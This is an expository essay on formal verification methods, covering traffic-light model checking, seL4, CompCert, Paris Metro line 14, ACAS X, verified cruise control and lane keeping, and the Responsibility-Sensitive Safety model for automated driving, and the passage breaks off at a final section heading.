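# Formal and computational methods in narrow tasks and in open-ended ones: the case of driving

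## What a mathematical guarantee needs, and why driving does not supply it

Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a system has a stated property in every case a model allows. They date from the 1960s, and chip makers and software companies now use them to check circuits, communication protocols and device drivers. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task without a human driver. Taxis using these systems already carry passengers in several cities, but nobody has proved an ADS safe in the way engineers prove a circuit correct, mainly because of what a proof needs before it can start.

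*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs to a guarantee: a model of the system; an environment model, which describes the world around the system mathematically and, for a car, includes how other road users may behave; and a specification, which states precisely what the system must do or must never do. The fourth part of a guarantee is a proof or an exhaustive check that links these three. The result is a yes or a no, and a no normally comes with a counterexample, which is a step-by-step run of the system that ends in a violation of the specification.

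In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) writes a mathematical guarantee as E, M ⊨ P, which reads "in environment E, system M satisfies property P". For a self-driving car, M is the car and E is "traffic, roads, pedestrians, buildings, and so on". Wing notes that whoever carries out the proof has to assume that E and P are correct. The guarantee does not cover anything that E leaves out, so most of the difficulty is in specifying what "and so on" includes.

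### Two traffic lights

An example is a crossing of two roads, A and B, with one traffic light for each. Each light shows red, amber or green, so the pair has 3 × 3 = 9 colour combinations. The specification is that at least one light must always be red, which forbids the four combinations in which neither is red.

| | B red | B amber | B green |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A red** | allowed | allowed | allowed |
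| **A amber** | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| **A green** | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |

The controller starts with both lights red and follows three rules: a light may turn green only when both are red, green turns to amber, and amber turns to red. From the start, either A or B turns green. That light turns amber and then red, so both lights are red again. The controller can reach five combinations, and the table allows all five, which completes the check.

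Suppose an engineer lets a light turn green as soon as the other shows amber, to save a few seconds. The same search now finds a path that starts with both lights red, then goes to A green, then A amber, and then A amber with B green. This path is a counterexample, and the engineer can see from it which rule to repair.

Even the sound controller has a flaw that the specification does not catch. Its rules allow road A to get green again and again while road B waits for ever. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) distinguishes safety properties (nothing bad happens) from liveness properties (something good happens), and "never both non-red" is purely a safety property. Two lights stuck on red would satisfy it. To give B its turn, the controller must remember whose turn it is, which takes one extra bit and doubles the nine combinations to eighteen.

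So far the guarantee concerns only the lamps. The town presumably cares about collisions, and a proof about collisions needs an environment model, which states how traffic is assumed to behave. It might assume that drivers stop at red and that a vehicle entering on green leaves the crossing before the other road gets its green. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) describes seeing a tractor so slow that it was only half-way across when the cross-light changed. He also mentions that bicycles contain too little metal to trigger the detectors under the road. The lights did not malfunction in either case, but their designers had modelled traffic as cars.

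### How the cases multiply

Checking nine cases by hand takes a minute, but the number of cases grows very quickly with the number of things that move. *Formal System Modeling* (Tripakis, 2019) gives the arithmetic. Ten components with ten states each have 10^10 joint states. Doubling the states of each component raises that to about ten trillion (10^13), whereas doubling the number of components raises it to 10^20. A busy junction might hold 20 road users. If each has only 100 possible states, a coarse grid of positions and speeds, the junction has 100^20 = 10^40 combinations. A computer that checked a billion combinations every second would need 10^31 seconds, more than twenty trillion times the age of the universe.

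Modern methods do not check the cases one at a time, so that figure alone is a poor reason to say that nobody can prove a car safe, though people often cite it.

### Model checking, theorem proving and reachability analysis

Model checking automates the search through the traffic-light table. The engineer writes the system as a finite graph of states and the specification in temporal logic, a notation for what always, never or eventually happens, and a program searches the graph. The traffic-light rule becomes G¬(A ∧ B), which means that it is always (G) not the case (¬) that A is non-red and (∧) B is non-red. Checking states one by one works for up to about a million of them, according to Clarke and colleagues. Symbolic methods, which store huge sets of states as compact formulas, have handled more than 10^120, because circuits and protocols are regular enough for a short formula to describe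 many states. Engineers also shrink the graph by merging states that differ only in detail they consider irrelevant. The merged graph allows everything that the original allows and sometimes more. A safety property that holds in the merged graph therefore also holds in the original, but a counterexample may be spurious, a path that exists only because of the simplification.

Theorem proving uses an argument instead of a search. All the lights start red, so at most one is non-red. No rule can raise the number of non-red lights above one, because a light turns green only when all the lights are red, going from green to amber leaves the number unchanged, and going from amber to red lowers it. The same argument proves this for a junction with two hundred lights without checking any of its roughly 10^95 combinations. Such proofs take a lot of work to write. Emerson, in an interview in Communications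 of the ACM, recalled "15-page papers proving that a half-page program was correct". Software now checks the steps of such proofs and fills in some of them, but a person still has to find the idea for anything difficult.

A moving car's position and speed vary continuously, so a finite graph or a count of colours does not suit it. Reachability analysis works with regions instead. It takes another vehicle's current position and speed, along with limits on how hard that vehicle can brake or accelerate, and computes everywhere it could be after one second, after two, and so on. If the automated car's planned path stays clear of all these regions, nothing the other vehicle does within those limits leads to a collision.

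The guarantee then depends on the limits assumed for acceleration. If a vehicle travels at 30 metres per second and keeps its acceleration between −3 and 2 metres per second squared, its possible positions three seconds later cover 22.5 metres of road. With limits of −10 and 10, they cover 90 metres. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which uses such regions to pick out the objects that matter to a car, adopts the narrower limits as typical driving, because values around 10 would flag nearly every object as a collision risk. The narrower limits are sensible for that purpose, but a safety proof based on them would leave out every driver who brakes hard in an emergency.

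Computing time is also a constraint. According to *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025), precise reachability analysis is too slow to run on the road in complex surroundings, while faster approximations overestimate risk and make the car overcautious. When the analysis does succeed, its result still depends on assumptions. *SanDRA* (2025), which uses a language model to choose manoeuvres and reachability analysis to check them, guarantees collision-free driving only when other road users' behaviour fits the assumed traffic rules and modelling assumptions.

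### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification is the right one. A proof can provide only verification. Smith illustrates the gap with a programmer who wants to split a number C into factors. She specifies that the program must return A and B such that A × B = C. She writes the program, proves that it meets the specification and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14, although the proof contains no mistake. If she amends the specification to exclude 1, −1 and −14 will still satisfy it.

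The remedy is to write better specifications, and people do, but they have no procedure for deciding when to stop. Emerson calls what a customer wants a "pre-formal notion". In his part of the 2009 lecture, Sifakis observes that researchers disagree on what would make a set of requirements complete, and he thinks absolute completeness is probably unattainable for any non-trivial system.

An environment model can fail validation in the same way. On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, indicated a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up the rising moon. Smith argues that a proof that the software met its specification would not have helped, because nobody had put the moon in the model. He would replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", because a proof compares one formal description with another, not with the world. He still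 thinks the work is worth doing, partly because it forces designers to set out their model explicitly, and they often find bugs as they do so. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, goes further in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, writing that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. If she is even roughly right, a proof that software meets its written requirements guards against the less common cause of these accidents.

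### What is inside an automated driving system

Engineers commonly divide an ADS into sensing, planning and acting. Sensing, or perception, turns raw data from cameras and other sensors into a description of the surroundings, such as the positions and speeds of a lorry ahead and a cyclist to the right. Planning predicts what other road users will do and chooses a path. Acting turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration. Acting is the stage most like the systems engineers already know how to verify, because a few equations describe the physics of a braking car.

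Sensing is the part of driving furthest from meeting these conditions. *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving* (Burgio, Ferrando and Villani, 2024) reports that most perception software relies heavily on machine learning, and that in industry many modules come from outside suppliers as black boxes. The behaviour of a learned component, usually a neural network, comes from training data rather than written rules. Ordinary verification starts from the design or source code and assumes that the behaviour follows from it. Khlaaf and Ryan point out in *Verification of the learned model* that the design of a learned component determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Researchers can prove some narrower properties of such networks, but they cannot yet prove that a network recognises pedestrians.

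The standards body SAE International rates how much of the driving the machine does on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 0 the human does everything. Level 1 assists with either steering or speed and Level 2 with both, while the human keeps watching the road. At Level 3 the system drives under certain conditions, and the human must take over on request. At Level 4 it needs no human within its stated conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD), and Level 5 has no such limits. Systems at Level 3 and above are called automated driving systems (ADS), and today's driverless taxis are at Level 4. A guarantee has to cover more at higher levels, because at Level 2 the environment model can include an attentive human who catches mistakes, though whether real drivers stay attentive is again a question of validation.

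### Why driving is an open-ended task

In an open-ended task, nobody can list all the possible situations in advance or write down the correct outcomes in full. Driving meets both conditions, and the surroundings complicate it further by responding to the car.

The first requirement is a list of possible situations. Seshia and colleagues write that, for a driver in rush-hour city traffic, it may be impossible even to define all the variables a model should contain, let alone all their possible values. The figure of 10^40 therefore understates the problem. It assumes that each road user has 100 states, which leave out whether a pedestrian is looking at her phone and whether something on a lorry's roof is about to come off. When the environment is not fully known, the standard approach in formal methods is to let it do anything that nobody has ruled out. This works for a device driver, whose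 interface with the rest of the computer is well defined. In traffic, the same team expects it to produce too many spurious bug reports to be useful. For example, if the model lets any pedestrian jump into the road at any moment, every car that passes a pavement at normal speed counts as unsafe.

Edge cases come from what is not on the list. An edge case is a rare situation, or a rare combination of ordinary conditions, that the system has been neither designed nor trained to handle. Low sun, a wet road and a workman waving traffic through a red light are each ordinary, but a system that can handle each one may still fail when all three occur together.

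Correct behaviour is only partly written down. No one has a formula that separates images of human beings from images of everything else, and *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing systems with learned components, calls formally specifying perception extremely difficult, if not impossible. Seshia and colleagues propose to avoid this problem by specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead of the recogniser. A rule such as "keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to formalise and can be written without reference to a neural network.

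This is a real advance, but it mostly shifts the difficulty elsewhere. The planner can keep its distance only from objects that the sensing stage has reported, so the proof still needs an assumption about the recogniser. Even a parked car satisfies the distance rule, just as lights stuck on red satisfy theirs. Good driving also involves deciding when to edge out and whether to cross a solid line to pass a broken-down van. Written rules settle some of these questions and leave the rest to judgement.

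Finally, other people react to the car and may learn to take advantage of it, a problem that chip designers don't face with the rest of a circuit. Researchers have modelled human drivers as free to do anything within bounds, as random processes, and as agents whose goals an algorithm infers from recorded behaviour. The Berkeley group points out that the accuracy of the inferred models depends on the quality of the data and on the features that a designer thought to include. Better data will not entirely solve the problem, because recordings of how people behave around human drivers don't show how they will behave around the new car. If pedestrians discover that a driverless taxi always yields, some of them will probably start to walk out in front of it, and an environment model that was accurate at the time of the proof will no longer be accurate.

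Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry suggest looking for assumptions about the surroundings that are strong enough to make a proof possible and simple enough for the car to monitor as it drives. They report that this has worked in simple cases. Engineers would then try to prove "this car is safe while these conditions hold" instead of "this car is safe in traffic", and they have some chance of succeeding. The car would also need a safe way to respond if one of the conditions failed, for example when it was halfway across a junction.

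## Narrow systems that have been proved correct

Guarantees of the form "safe while these conditions hold" already exist for several real systems. Engineers have proved properties of an operating-system kernel, a compiler and the control software of a Paris metro line, and researchers have applied similar methods to an aircraft collision-avoidance system and two driver-assistance functions. The proofs vary greatly in how much work they require and what they assume.

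### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware directly and keeps other programs apart. Its developers proved that the C code always behaves as an abstract specification prescribes. This property, functional correctness, is much stronger than "the kernel never crashes", because it settles what the kernel will do in every situation.

According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof covers 7,500 of the C lines. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of code it covers. People wrote it by hand and a program called Isabelle checked it, since nobody on the team could keep all of it in their head. The project took about 25 person-years. Roughly twelve of those went into verifying the kernel and most of the rest into tools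 and proof libraries.

Twelve person-years for 7,500 lines is about 600 lines per person per year. If the effort grew only in proportion to the code, which is optimistic, a million lines would take about 1,600 person-years. Language models that write proofs may reduce the labour, but the proofs would still depend on the assumptions.

The proof in the team's article *seL4* assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code all work correctly. The assumption about the compiler was a concern because a processor runs the compiled binary, and the compiler's writers may have interpreted the rules of C differently from the kernel's writers. The seL4 project has since extended its proofs down to the binary, so the kernel no longer depends on a correct compiler. It still depends on correct hardware, and a flipped bit in a memory chip can cause even a fully proved kernel to fail.

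### The CompCert compiler

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the programs it produces behave as their source code specifies. Outsiders ran the same random tests on it as on ordinary compilers, which provides rare evidence of how much a proof helps in practice.

*Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (2011) presents Csmith, a program that generates random but valid C programs. Its creators gave these to several compilers and compared the results, since a disagreement means that at least one compiler is wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert's silent mistranslations came from bugs in parts that its proof did not cover. When the paper was finished, its creators could find no code-generation bugs in CompCert's latest version.

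A proof could hardly get a better result from testing than that. But the testers warn that proofs usually don't cover parsers, libraries and file handling. Users of CompCert also have to trust the formal descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions, as well as Coq, the software that checked the proof.

### The driverless trains of line 14

Line 14 of the Paris Metro, originally called Météor, was the city's first driverless line. Matra Transport International developed its control system for RATP, the public transport operator, and wrote the safety-critical software with the B method. Engineers who use B start with an abstract model and state conditions that must always hold, for example that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. They then refine the model in steps, proving at each step that the more detailed version conforms to the previous one. The last version is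 detailed enough for a program to translate into ordinary code. For line 14, more than 110,000 lines of B became 86,000 lines of Ada, over ten times as many lines as in the verified part of seL4.

The manufacturer has reported that B costs no more than conventional methods, and less once validation is included. This contrasts sharply with seL4, but the manufacturer has an interest in the result.

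To guard against hardware faults, Matra combined B with a "vital coded processor", which attaches check codes to the data so that a fault shows up as an invalid code. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*, by Boulanger and Gallardo, describes how the operator, RATP, had its own team draw up lists of tests to run on the finished software, in addition to the proof.

The line's record is good. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) reports that the software is still in use after more than 25 years, and quotes an RATP manager who found it "almost perfect the first time". CLEARSY sells the tool that supports the B method, so this is partly advertising, but RATP's *Ligne 14 Heritage* reports more than a billion passengers so far. It is hard to tell how much of this record is due to the proof, because the trains also run on a closed track.

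### Aircraft collision avoidance

Large passenger aircraft carry a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration started ACAS X to replace the existing system, TCAS, and sponsored a team to verify it during development. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, define a near-collision as two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The other aircraft (the "intruder") must therefore stay out of a flat cylinder around the aircraft that carries the system.

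ACAS X chooses among 16 instructions, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", by looking up scores in a very large table. A computer filled in the table by weighing the probability of a near-collision against the nuisance of needless alarms. No table could prevent every near-collision, because no instruction helps two aircraft that are flying head-on and already too close. The team therefore worked out in which situations each instruction is certain to work, and compared the results with the table. ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can use neural networks instead of the table, and these need other methods of proof.

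Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, derive these safe regions from the least that an obedient pilot will do. A pilot who receives an instruction to climb accelerates upwards at a rate of at least a, normally a quarter of gravity, until the aircraft reaches the required vertical speed u, and then holds at least that speed. If the vertical speed at the start is v, the smallest height the aircraft can have gained after t seconds is

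- vt + at²/2 while it is still accelerating, that is, until t = (u − v)/a
- ut − (u − v)²/(2a) from then on.

Every flight path that follows the instruction lies on or above this curve, so the intruder is safe if it always stays beside or below a puck that moves along the curve. For example, an aircraft in level flight that is instructed to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) takes about 5.5 seconds to gain 100 feet. If an intruder at the same height closes at 800 feet per second, the instruction is safe only if the two aircraft are at least about 5,000 feet apart when the climb begins.

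Aircraft move continuously while instructions change in jumps, and a system that combines the two is called a hybrid system. The team used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for such systems, to prove that no near-collision can occur as long as the intruder is in the safe region of every instruction when the pilot receives it. The proof holds for any number of changes of instruction.

A computer then checked the formula against all 648,591,384,375 grid points of the table. With a pilot who takes three seconds to react, 97.7 per cent of the points were either safe or could not have been made safe by any other instruction. That figure is not a success rate, because it includes points that were not safe. At the remaining 2.3 per cent, about 15 billion points, a provably safe instruction existed, but the table gave a different one that the team could not prove safe. Many of these cases are less alarming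 than they sound, because the pilot in the 2015 model follows one instruction forever, whereas ACAS X would often correct it later.

Other counterexamples exposed real faults. In one, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally, and the gap closes at 180 feet per second. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descends at 3,000 feet per minute while the other aircraft climbs at the same rate. If both carry on, they pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds, still more than 1,800 feet apart. The table's instruction is "do not climb", so the pilot levels off, and about 20 seconds later the intruder descends into the puck. The investigation traced this mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers began improving.

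The proof assumes that the system knows both aircraft's positions and speeds perfectly, that neither aircraft turns, that the intruder keeps a constant speed and that the pilot complies. Jeannin and colleagues defend the assumption of straight flight by noting that most aircraft fly straight most of the time. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) consider earlier analyses' limits on the intruder's manoeuvres severe, and treat collision avoidance as a game instead. Pilots also may not comply with the system's advice, since air traffic control can contradict it. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice.

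The comparison covers only the grid points. Between them, ACAS X combines the scores of neighbouring points and can give an instruction that is not the best at any of them. The comparison also omits the corrections that the system makes in flight for nearby ground or a second intruder.

### Cruise control and lane keeping

The driving functions closest to these examples are adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, and lane keeping. The proofs for both rely on invariant sets, which are sets of states that a system never leaves once inside.

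A car that can brake at up to 4 metres per second squared needs v²/8 metres to stop from speed v, which is 50 metres at 20 metres per second. If the car is approaching a wall, the states in which its distance from the wall is at least v²/8 form an invariant set under full braking. Full braking shortens the distance to the wall and the stopping distance by the same amount at every moment, so a car that brakes fully stays in the set. The larger set of all states in which the car has not yet hit the wall is not invariant, since it includes a car 10 metres away at 20 metres per second, which is bound to crash.

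Engineers call such a set control invariant. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (2026) stresses that this property only means that a safe command exists in every state of the set, and that a particular controller may still fail to choose it. To prevent this, *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (2016) builds the set into the controller, which changes the normal command only as much as needed to keep the car inside the set.

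*Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) presents CoCoSaFe, a three-stage framework that checks existing controllers by working directly on their C++ code.

The formal model describes the state with five numbers: the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead, the gap between them, the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its heading. Equations of motion link these to the two commands, acceleration and the curvature of the car's path. The model covers speeds from 1 to 130 kilometres per hour and limits braking to 4 metres per second squared for the car and 2 for the vehicle ahead. The gap must be at least 5 metres and at least 0.8 seconds, and the car must stay within 2 metres of the lane's centre.

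Cruise control and lane keeping depend on each other, because steering can't hold a car in a sharp bend if it is going too fast. The team separates them with a contract, a guarantee that one component's output meets a condition whenever its input meets another. The cruise control must keep the speed at or below √(gμ/κ), where g is gravity, μ the friction between tyres and road, and κ the curvature. The lane keeper must in turn stay within a fixed range of curvatures. With the study's friction value of 0.8, the speed limit is 130 kilometres per hour in a bend with a radius of 167 metres and 26 in the tightest bend the model allows. If a wet road halves the friction, the limit in the 167-metre bend drops to 92, and the proof no longer applies because it assumes the higher friction.

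For each function, a program computes the set of states from which the car can always stay within its limits, however the road and the vehicle ahead vary within their own limits. It produces ten such sets for different curvatures and thirteen for different speeds, and the slowest set took six minutes to compute. A bounded model checker, which explores every path through a program up to a fixed number of loop repetitions, then checks that if the car starts in any state in the set and the controller's code runs, the car is still in the set 0.2 seconds later. Checking one step is enough, because a sequence of steps can't leave the set unless one of them does.

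The team tried seven controllers from the literature.

| Controller | Function | Lines of code | Result | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching proportional | cruise control | 10 | failed | 3.0 |
| Non-linear | cruise control | 15 | failed | 5.1 |
| Model-predictive | cruise control | 5,521 | passed | 6.1 |
| Neural network | cruise control | 1,672 | failed | 21.4 |
| Proportional-integral | lane keeping | 8 | failed | 2.5 |
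| Geometric | lane keeping | 12 | failed | 4.9 |
| Model-predictive | lane keeping | 1,521 | passed | 7.8 |

Only the model-predictive controllers, which plan a few steps ahead by optimisation, passed with their initial settings. They have the limits and the equations of motion built in, and the cruise-control version also receives the acceleration of the vehicle ahead, which the simpler ones do not use. The cruise controllers that failed braked too little when the vehicle ahead braked at its limit and the gap was short. The geometric lane keeper passed after the team doubled one tuning parameter, so a failure can be quite easy to repair. The model checker could not finish checking the neural network within its one-hour limit, although the network has only 151 parameters, so the team had to check the network and the surrounding code separately.

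The results in this section assume that distances and lane positions are correct. Nenchev and colleagues assume "perfect perception", meaning the controller always has complete and accurate information about its surroundings. If the radar overstates the distance to the vehicle ahead by 10 metres, a verified controller can give a command that suits the reported gap but is wrong for the real one. They note that a model can include some sensor errors, and recommend testing with real data alongside the proof. The proof also assumes that the engine, brakes and steering respond as modelled. Whether they do depends on the vehicle, and *One Stack, Diverse Vehicles* (2025) addresses how to check that driving software stays safe on cars with different hardware.

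The limit on the other vehicle's braking matters just as much. Suppose both vehicles travel at 130 kilometres per hour with a gap of 1.8 seconds, or about 65 metres, as in the study. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 326 metres to stop, and the car behind, which brakes at 4, needs only 163. In an emergency the vehicle ahead might brake at 8 and stop within 82 metres. The car behind would have only about 147 metres to stop, less than the 163 it needs, so it would hit the vehicle ahead unless a separate emergency system braked harder than the cruise control can.

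### Why these proofs were possible

All of these systems have a small interface with the world. A cruise controller receives a few numbers and returns one, and a compiler reads text. seL4 is the most instructive case, because programs that run on it may be hostile and the proof holds whatever they attempt. They can reach the kernel only through a fixed set of calls, so the team could cover every call without predicting what any program would do.

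The specifications are also stable. The meaning of a C program rarely changes, and nobody disputes that trains and aircraft should not collide. Where physics is involved, it is mostly the physics of speed and acceleration, which is well understood.

Designers' control over the surroundings varies more, and the guarantees get weaker as that control declines. The designers of ACAS X have no control over the intruder's pilot, so the proof had to assume that the intruder flies straight. Nenchev and colleagues had to assume gentle braking for much the same reason.

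Line 14 carries passengers through a large city without a driver, which challenges the view that driving is beyond proof. The B method would also work on software for a taxi, but the railway makes the driving task simpler. Rails steer the train, so a single number gives its position along the line. Tunnels keep out cyclists and delivery vans, and doors along the platform edge keep passengers off the track. The system also handles manually driven trains, but their drivers cannot swerve or overtake. Equipment on the track and on board locates the trains, so no camera has to recognise them. Stopping is usually safe because the system can hold the trains behind, whereas a driverless taxi that stops halfway across a junction cannot control the traffic around it.

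RATP kept pedestrians out of the trains' way by closing off the track. When it extended line 14 to nearly 30 kilometres in June 2024, the new stretches were closed track as well, so the old assumptions about the surroundings could largely carry over. A taxi company that moves into a new district, by contrast, has to take the streets as they are. Motorways are the roads most like a closed track, since they have no crossings and normally no pedestrians. This is probably one reason why cruise control and lane keeping were among the first driving functions that researchers verified.

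## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a proof of collision avoidance and its assumptions

Any proof that a car will avoid collisions on open streets has to assume something about other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, proposed such assumptions in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) and built a proof on them. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), gives formulas for safe distances and rules for what a car must do when a distance is no longer safe. They argue that a car that follows these rules never causes a collision, as long as other road users stay within certain limits.

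### Why not absolute safety

The Mobileye team calls an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it. No action on a busy highway meets this definition. A car with other vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides cannot avoid a crash if one of them swerves into it, and a car on any highway with more than two lanes will end up in that position. They write that forbidding that position "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

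Their alternative comes from tort law, under which anyone whose actions could harm others owes them reasonable care. Drivers can't prepare for the worst that everyone else might do, so they prepare for the worst they consider reasonable, and RSS quantifies that judgement. The team wanted RSS to match how people assign fault and to let a car drive briskly enough not to block traffic. They also wanted a proof, partly because they believe nobody could drive enough test miles to show a car is safe enough. Many plausible definitions of careful driving rule out a proof, since a harmless-looking move can lead to a crash several seconds later that is the car's own fault.

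RSS formalises five common-sense rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. Mobileye would benefit from a definition of fault that rarely applied to its own cars, so the assumptions deserve close scrutiny.

### The safe following distance

The simplest case has two cars in one lane, driving in the same direction, and neither ever reverses. Suppose the front car brakes as hard as anyone can reasonably expect. The rear car takes a moment to respond and, at worst, is accelerating during that moment. It then brakes, at a rate it can always achieve, until it stops. The smallest gap that prevents a collision is

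d = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max))

where

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ is the rear car's response time
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during the response time
- b_min is the least braking the rear car commits to afterwards
- b_max is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

During the response time, the rear car covers v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² and reaches speed v_r + ρa. Braking to a stop from that speed takes another (v_r + ρa)²/(2 b_min). The front car travels v_f²/(2 b_max) before it stops, and the formula subtracts this distance because the rear car can use that stretch of road. When the front car is much faster, the result can be negative, and the max replaces it with zero.

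This compares only where the two cars stop, so the proof must also rule out a collision before then. After the two speeds become equal, the front car is slower because it brakes harder, so the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.4 metres while it responds, reaches 21.5 metres per second and then needs 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43.2 metres. The table changes one assumption at a time.

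| Change to the example | Safe distance (metres) |
|---|---|
| None | 43.2 |
| Rear car commits to braking at 6 | 23.9 |
| Rear car takes a full second to respond | 62.6 |
| Front car can brake at 10 | 48.2 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 68.2 |
| Rear car can brake only at 2, for example on ice | 100.9 |

If a car keeps 43.2 metres behind a vehicle that can brake at 10 metres per second squared, the proof doesn't cover it, because the proof requires a gap of 48.2 metres. In the worst case, the rear car still needs another 5 metres to stop when it reaches the stationary front car, and hits it at about 6 metres per second (23 kilometres per hour). The rear car may be able to avoid the crash by braking harder than the minimum it committed to, but nothing guarantees that it will.

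The formula also needs b_min to be smaller than b_max. The cruise-control study by Nenchev and colleagues assumed the reverse, with braking of 4 metres per second squared for the rear car and 2 for the front car. With those values, an instant response, and initial speeds of 30 metres per second for the rear car and 20 for the front car, the formula gives a safe distance of 12.5 metres. But the rear car would close 25 metres before the speeds matched, so the two would collide while both were still moving.

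### From one gap to a whole journey

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than the safe distance. "Dangerous" here means only that the rear car has to start responding. In the proper response, it may accelerate by at most a for ρ seconds and must then brake at b_min or more until the gap is safe again. If it stops and the gap is still unsafe, it must stay stopped. The front car must never brake harder than b_max.

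The guarantee for a whole journey is a proof by induction:

1. A car may not set off in a dangerous situation, so the gap is safe when the journey starts.
2. From any safe moment, the gap either stays safe for the rest of the journey or at some point shrinks to exactly d. If it stays safe there is no collision, since the gap must pass through d before it can reach zero.
3. When the gap equals d, the rear car has exactly the room that the formula allows for. The proper response therefore either restores a safe gap or stops the car before it touches the one in front.
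4. A car that has stopped waits for a safe gap before it moves. In both cases the situation is safe again, and the argument returns to step 2.

### Other lanes, junctions and bystanders

On a wider road, a situation is dangerous only when the lengthways and sideways distances are both unsafe, because two cars must be close in both directions to collide. The safe sideways distance is calculated in the same way as the lengthways one. If each car can accelerate sideways at 1 metre per second squared for half a second and then brakes sideways at the same rate, each can move 25 centimetres towards the other, so they need half a metre between them plus a small margin.

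The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars driving side by side are already too close lengthways, so if one drifts towards the other, it must stop drifting. Cars in the same lane are already too close sideways, so if the gap shrinks, the rear car must brake. A driver who cuts in from the next lane with too little room therefore breaks the rules, but the driver behind does not. The driver behind must still brake or swerve to avoid the crash if they can do so without endangering anyone else.

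At junctions, one route has priority. A car on the main road need not slow down for another that is approaching a stop sign and can still stop in time. A green light gives priority too, but if a car is stuck in the middle of the junction, an approaching driver who has room to brake must do so.

Each neighbour puts a limit on the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the strictest. For the busy junction with 20 road users and 10^40 combinations of states, this takes 20 short calculations. The shortcut depends on the choice of rules. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, that duty could contradict the duty to brake for the car in front, and the software would have to consider all the vehicles together. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left that duty out for this reason.

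### The logic behind the rules

Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a logician's introduction to the model, describes each rule as a condition paired with a proper response. The car can't know the future, but it can check the condition immediately, because the condition may depend only on present values, such as current speeds and positions. If the condition holds, carrying out the response from that moment avoids a collision.

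The rules also work as contracts between drivers. The proof that one car is safe assumes that the others act responsibly, so each rule must also make its own car act responsibly so that the others can rely on it. For the following distance, Hasuo proves that the car is safe under this assumption. He can argue only informally that the rule makes the car act responsibly, because RSS states its five principles in everyday language. Some assumptions do not come from the principles. For example, the principles do not cover a front car that is stopped instantly by a comet, and Hasuo excludes this case because nobody would blame the driver behind.

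He shows that no collision occurs during a whole trip if, at every moment, either the condition of some rule holds or the car is carrying out a response that it began while the condition held. Applying this theorem to a real car is difficult for two reasons. First, the rules must cover every situation the car meets, and each kind of situation needs its own rule and proof. Second, someone must prove that the car's software complies with the rules, although it contains numerical optimisers and learned components.

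Hasuo's workaround is the simplex architecture, which has two controllers and a switch. A complex controller drives most of the time. When the conditions of the rules are about to fail, the switch hands control to a simple controller that carries out the proper response, then returns it once the situation is safe. Nobody then needs to prove anything about the complex controller. But in situations that no rule covers, the complex controller has no backup and the safety guarantee doesn't apply. Hasuo thinks it is worth adding rules one by one, because a proved rule stays proved and could be used for decades. The theorems will remain valid, but their usefulness also depends on values for braking and response times, which may change as vehicles do.

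### A machine-checked version

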